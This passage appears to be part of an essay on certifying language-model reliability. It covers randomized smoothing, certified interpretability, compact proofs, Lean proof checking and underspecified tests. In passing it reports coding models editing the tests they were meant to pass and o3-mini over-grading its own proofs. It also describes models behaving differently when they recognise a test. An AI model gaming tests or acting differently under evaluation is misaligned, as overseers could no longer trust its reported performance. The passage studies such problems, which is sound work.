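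For text, the noise can consist of hiding words. Suppose a question has 20 words and each copy shows the model a random four of them. Changing one word of the question then affects only the copies that show that word, which is a fifth of them. In general, if each copy shows s words out of n, and W(n) is the number of ways to choose s words from n, then changing d words affects at most this share of the copies:

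Δ = 1 − W(n − d) / W(n)

The leading answer can lose at most Δ of the vote and its rival can gain at most Δ, so the result is certain to stand if the lead is greater than 2Δ. Suppose one answer leads by 85% to 15%, or 70 points. Changing one word can reduce the lead by at most 40 points, so the certificate covers every one-word change. It doesn't cover two-word changes, which could reduce the lead by 74 points. In practice, the tester estimates the vote from a sample, so the certificate holds only at a stated confidence level.

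A model that sees only four words out of 20 will not solve many problems. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the hidden words with similar ones, which lets it apply smoothing to maths word problems as well as to ordinary classification. But a synonym still carries some of the hidden word's meaning, so changing a word can affect even the copies that don't show it. The guarantee therefore also depends on an assumption about how stable the replacements are.

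*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes words instead, and deletes more of them from longer texts. Its certificates for text classification cover insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. In the typical case, they cover up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts than earlier certificates did. In a text of 200 words with a vocabulary of 50,000, that amounts to only about five more changed words, because each further substitution multiplies the number of possible texts by several million.

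Smoothing takes a lot of computation because it needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of each input, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). The vote also needs a small set of possible answers, so for models that write free text, the same study adds a classifier that sorts the outputs into classes before the vote. The certificate applies to the voting system, so it doesn't cover an answer that a user gets by asking the model directly, once.

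Smoothing has a more basic limitation as a test for accidents, because it certifies that the answer stays constant even where the correct answer changes. A system that always gives the same answer would get the largest possible certificate. Suppose a question asks how long a train journey lasts if it starts at 9:40 and ends at 11:10. Changing one word can move the arrival to 11:25, so a certificate covering every one-word change would prove that the system still answers "ninety minutes" when the journey takes 105.

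The tester can restrict the region to changes that preserve the right answer, such as synonyms. The certificate is then useful evidence of adherence, but it still shows nothing about sensitivity. A second certificate could cover rewordings of the 11:25 question, with 105 minutes as the constant answer. Together, the two would show that the system distinguishes these journeys across those rewordings, but every other journey would need its own certificate.

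Other methods calculate how far a change in the input can spread through the network. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies one to attention heads, components that draw information from other words, to certify which word a head gives the most weight to. The paper examines two heads in the first layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, that earlier researchers had identified as detecting repeated names. For the smallest range of input changes tested, the method certified that the most heavily weighted word would stay the same on all 60 prompts for one head, but on only one prompt for the other. Inspecting the heads on the original prompts alone could not have revealed this difference.

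But the regions are extremely small. Zhang and colleagues vary the lists of numbers that represent the words, and their standard variation is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word. Apart from the original text, the certificate therefore covers only inputs that no user could type. The team also certified regions spanning five paraphrases, but in a much smaller model. For deeper layers, its results rely on an error estimate from sampling plus a safety margin, which is weaker than a proof.

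### Proofs based on how a model works

A computer can exhaustively verify counterfactual conditions for a simple enough system. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) combines Lewis's counterfactuals with a formal logic of knowledge and time, and proves that a program can decide whether any system with finitely many states meets conditions written in the combined logic. Its example is a hiring system with 37 states, in which rejected applicants should always know what different application would have got them the job. A language model has far too many possible inputs to check one by one, so a proof about it has to cover many inputs at once, which requires knowing something about how the model works.

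Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 very small networks that pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. To find a shorter proof, the team first worked out the mechanism. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and copy the number with the most weight. The order in which the numbers appear has little effect.

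For each input, the team considered simpler inputs made only of its largest number, its last number and at most one of its other numbers. They proved that if a network of this type gets all the simpler inputs right, it also gets the original right. Checking the simpler inputs took about four million times less computation than checking every possible input.

| Proof | Computing operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
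|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the details of the weighting and copying | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantees weaken because a proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out. The networks are as accurate in the last row as in the first, but the explanation is only approximately true of them.

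A short proof with a good bound is also evidence about how the network produces its answers. If a network had memorised 16.8 million unrelated entries, nobody could prove much about it without looking at most of them. A much shorter proof is possible only if many answers have a common cause, which is Davies's third condition for tacit knowledge. Several explanations of a network may fit the same experiments, but this matters less for a proof, because any explanation that yields a good bound is enough.

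Even so, the bound is an average over all inputs. Only about one input in 3,600 has 10 as its largest number, so a network could meet a guarantee of 95.3% and still get every one of those inputs wrong. Gross and colleagues found a weak spot of this kind in the copying step, which is unreliable for numbers below about seven. This matters for roughly one input in 7,000.

These proofs are hard to extend to larger models, mainly because errors compound. Each part of an explanation is slightly inaccurate, and when nobody knows how the inaccuracies combine, the proof must allow for the worst case. In one attempt, Gross's team approximated three sets of weights separately, and the combined worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended compact explanations to another common type of layer, again in a small network for arithmetic.

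Writing a separate proof by hand for each model would also take too long. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes generating proofs automatically from a second network that describes all the layers of a model with one set of features. The researchers tried this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories and got a meaningful bound for a single layer, but the errors were too large for a useful bound on the whole model.

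Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, certified how closely such second networks match the models they describe. They first showed how fragile the descriptions can be by replacing one word of a sentence with a synonym and comparing the 20 most active features before and after. On a scale where 1 means identical sets and 0 means no overlap, the worst layer of one network for GPT-2 scored 0.27. In their example, a paraphrase of a request about cultivating a pathogen activated features for workplace culture, which could mislead someone using the features to screen requests.

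Some of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed for 21% of these small edits. Training the second network with verification in mind reduced the certified mismatch by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 features were certain to stay active when the wording changed. The method works one layer at a time and cannot yet combine the results into a guarantee for all of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards.

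### Checking the answer instead of the model

Someone who needs one right answer may not have to certify the model. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Both come with Lean versions, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. They prove that computing the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but without the minus signs, takes more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications over ordinary numbers.

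Some answers are easy to check even without Lean. The Jacobian conjecture was about polynomial functions that turn several numbers into several others. It held that if a certain determinant of such a function is a nonzero constant, another polynomial function reverses it. A single function that has such a determinant but sends two different points to the same place refutes the conjecture, and anyone can check this by expanding the determinant and plugging in the two points. A counterexample found with the AI model Fable refutes the conjecture in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

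A checker makes the user's belief safe regardless of how the model found the answer. Suppose a model writes proofs almost at random, and only one in 1,000 is valid. A user who believes only what Lean accepts will discard the invalid proofs and form no false beliefs. In Reynolds's terms, the arrangement of model and checker is dependable even though the model alone is not. The user still has no reason to believe the model's next answer before checking it.

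The same approach works for some software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, had earlier taken experts 20 person-years. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, which no amount of testing could establish. The proof does not cover larger inputs or show that the programs compute the right results.

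A checked proof is therefore only as useful as the claim it proves. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a careless translation can turn a false claim into a provable one. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies a specification that requires only a list in ascending order. The risk is greater when the model writes the claim as well as the proof, since coding models have edited the tests they were supposed to pass. Someone has to read the claim and its definitions and check that the proof adds no assumptions. This is usually much less work than reading the proof.

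Guido Melchior argues in *Knowing and Checking* (2019) that checking requires sensitivity but knowing does not. To check whether something is true, a person needs a method that would not indicate that it is true if it were false. Sosa's example of the bag of rubbish fits this account. Someone who has dropped the bag down the chute may know that it will reach the basement, but to check this they have to go down and look rather than rely on remembering that they dropped it.

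The requirement is still a real test in mathematics, even though a theorem could not have been false. Lean checks whether a particular text is a valid proof of a particular statement, and the text could easily have been invalid. If the model had written one faulty line, Lean would have rejected the text. Asking a second model to judge an answer is a check in Melchior's sense only if that model would reject a wrong answer. When o3-mini graded its own olympiad proofs far too generously, it was not checking them in this sense.

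Many questions have no automatic checker, but a user can often check part of an answer. If a model reports that the parties signed a contract on 15 March, the user can open the contract and look for the signature. Nobody can check a prognosis this way, so the user has to rely on what testers have found about the model.

### Differences that a test cannot detect

Melchior's condition applies to tests of models too. A test checks whether a model relies on a shortcut only if a model that did so would get a different result from one that didn't. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues found that standard tests often fail this condition (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). They trained sets of models that differed only in details such as the random starting point. The models in a set scored almost equally well on test data of the kind used in training,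 but some did much worse than others on data of a different kind. For example, models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina performed differently on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

D'Amour's team calls the problem underspecification, because the training data and test score don't determine which of many possible models training will produce. A larger sample does not solve it. Suppose one X-ray model uses the lungs and another uses the space above the shoulders, and the two features agree in every image from one hospital. Both models could pass 3,000 tests there and get the same bound of 0.1%. To tell them apart, the tester needs images in which the features disagree. One way to find them is to train several models and look for cases where their answers differ, since at least one must then be wrong.

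A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, even without any intention to deceive. Test questions often have a distinctive format, and training on similar questions may have taught the model to take more care with them. Whatever the cause, this difference breaks the assumption behind a statistical bound, that the tested cases come from the same distribution as the cases in real use. A model that answered every recognisable test question correctly but got half of all other questions wrong would pass 3,000 such tests and receive a bound of 0.1%.

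Testers can draw their questions from real use and remove signs of a test, but they then have to work out the right answers themselves, and they cannot be sure they have removed every sign the model might respond to. A proof about a model's weights avoids this problem because it covers every input in its region, whether or not the input looks like a test. A proof checker also avoids it, because it applies the same rules to every proof. But proofs about weights do not yet extend to large models, and proof checkers work only for claims that someone can state formally. For most questions people ask large models, only a statistical certificate is available.
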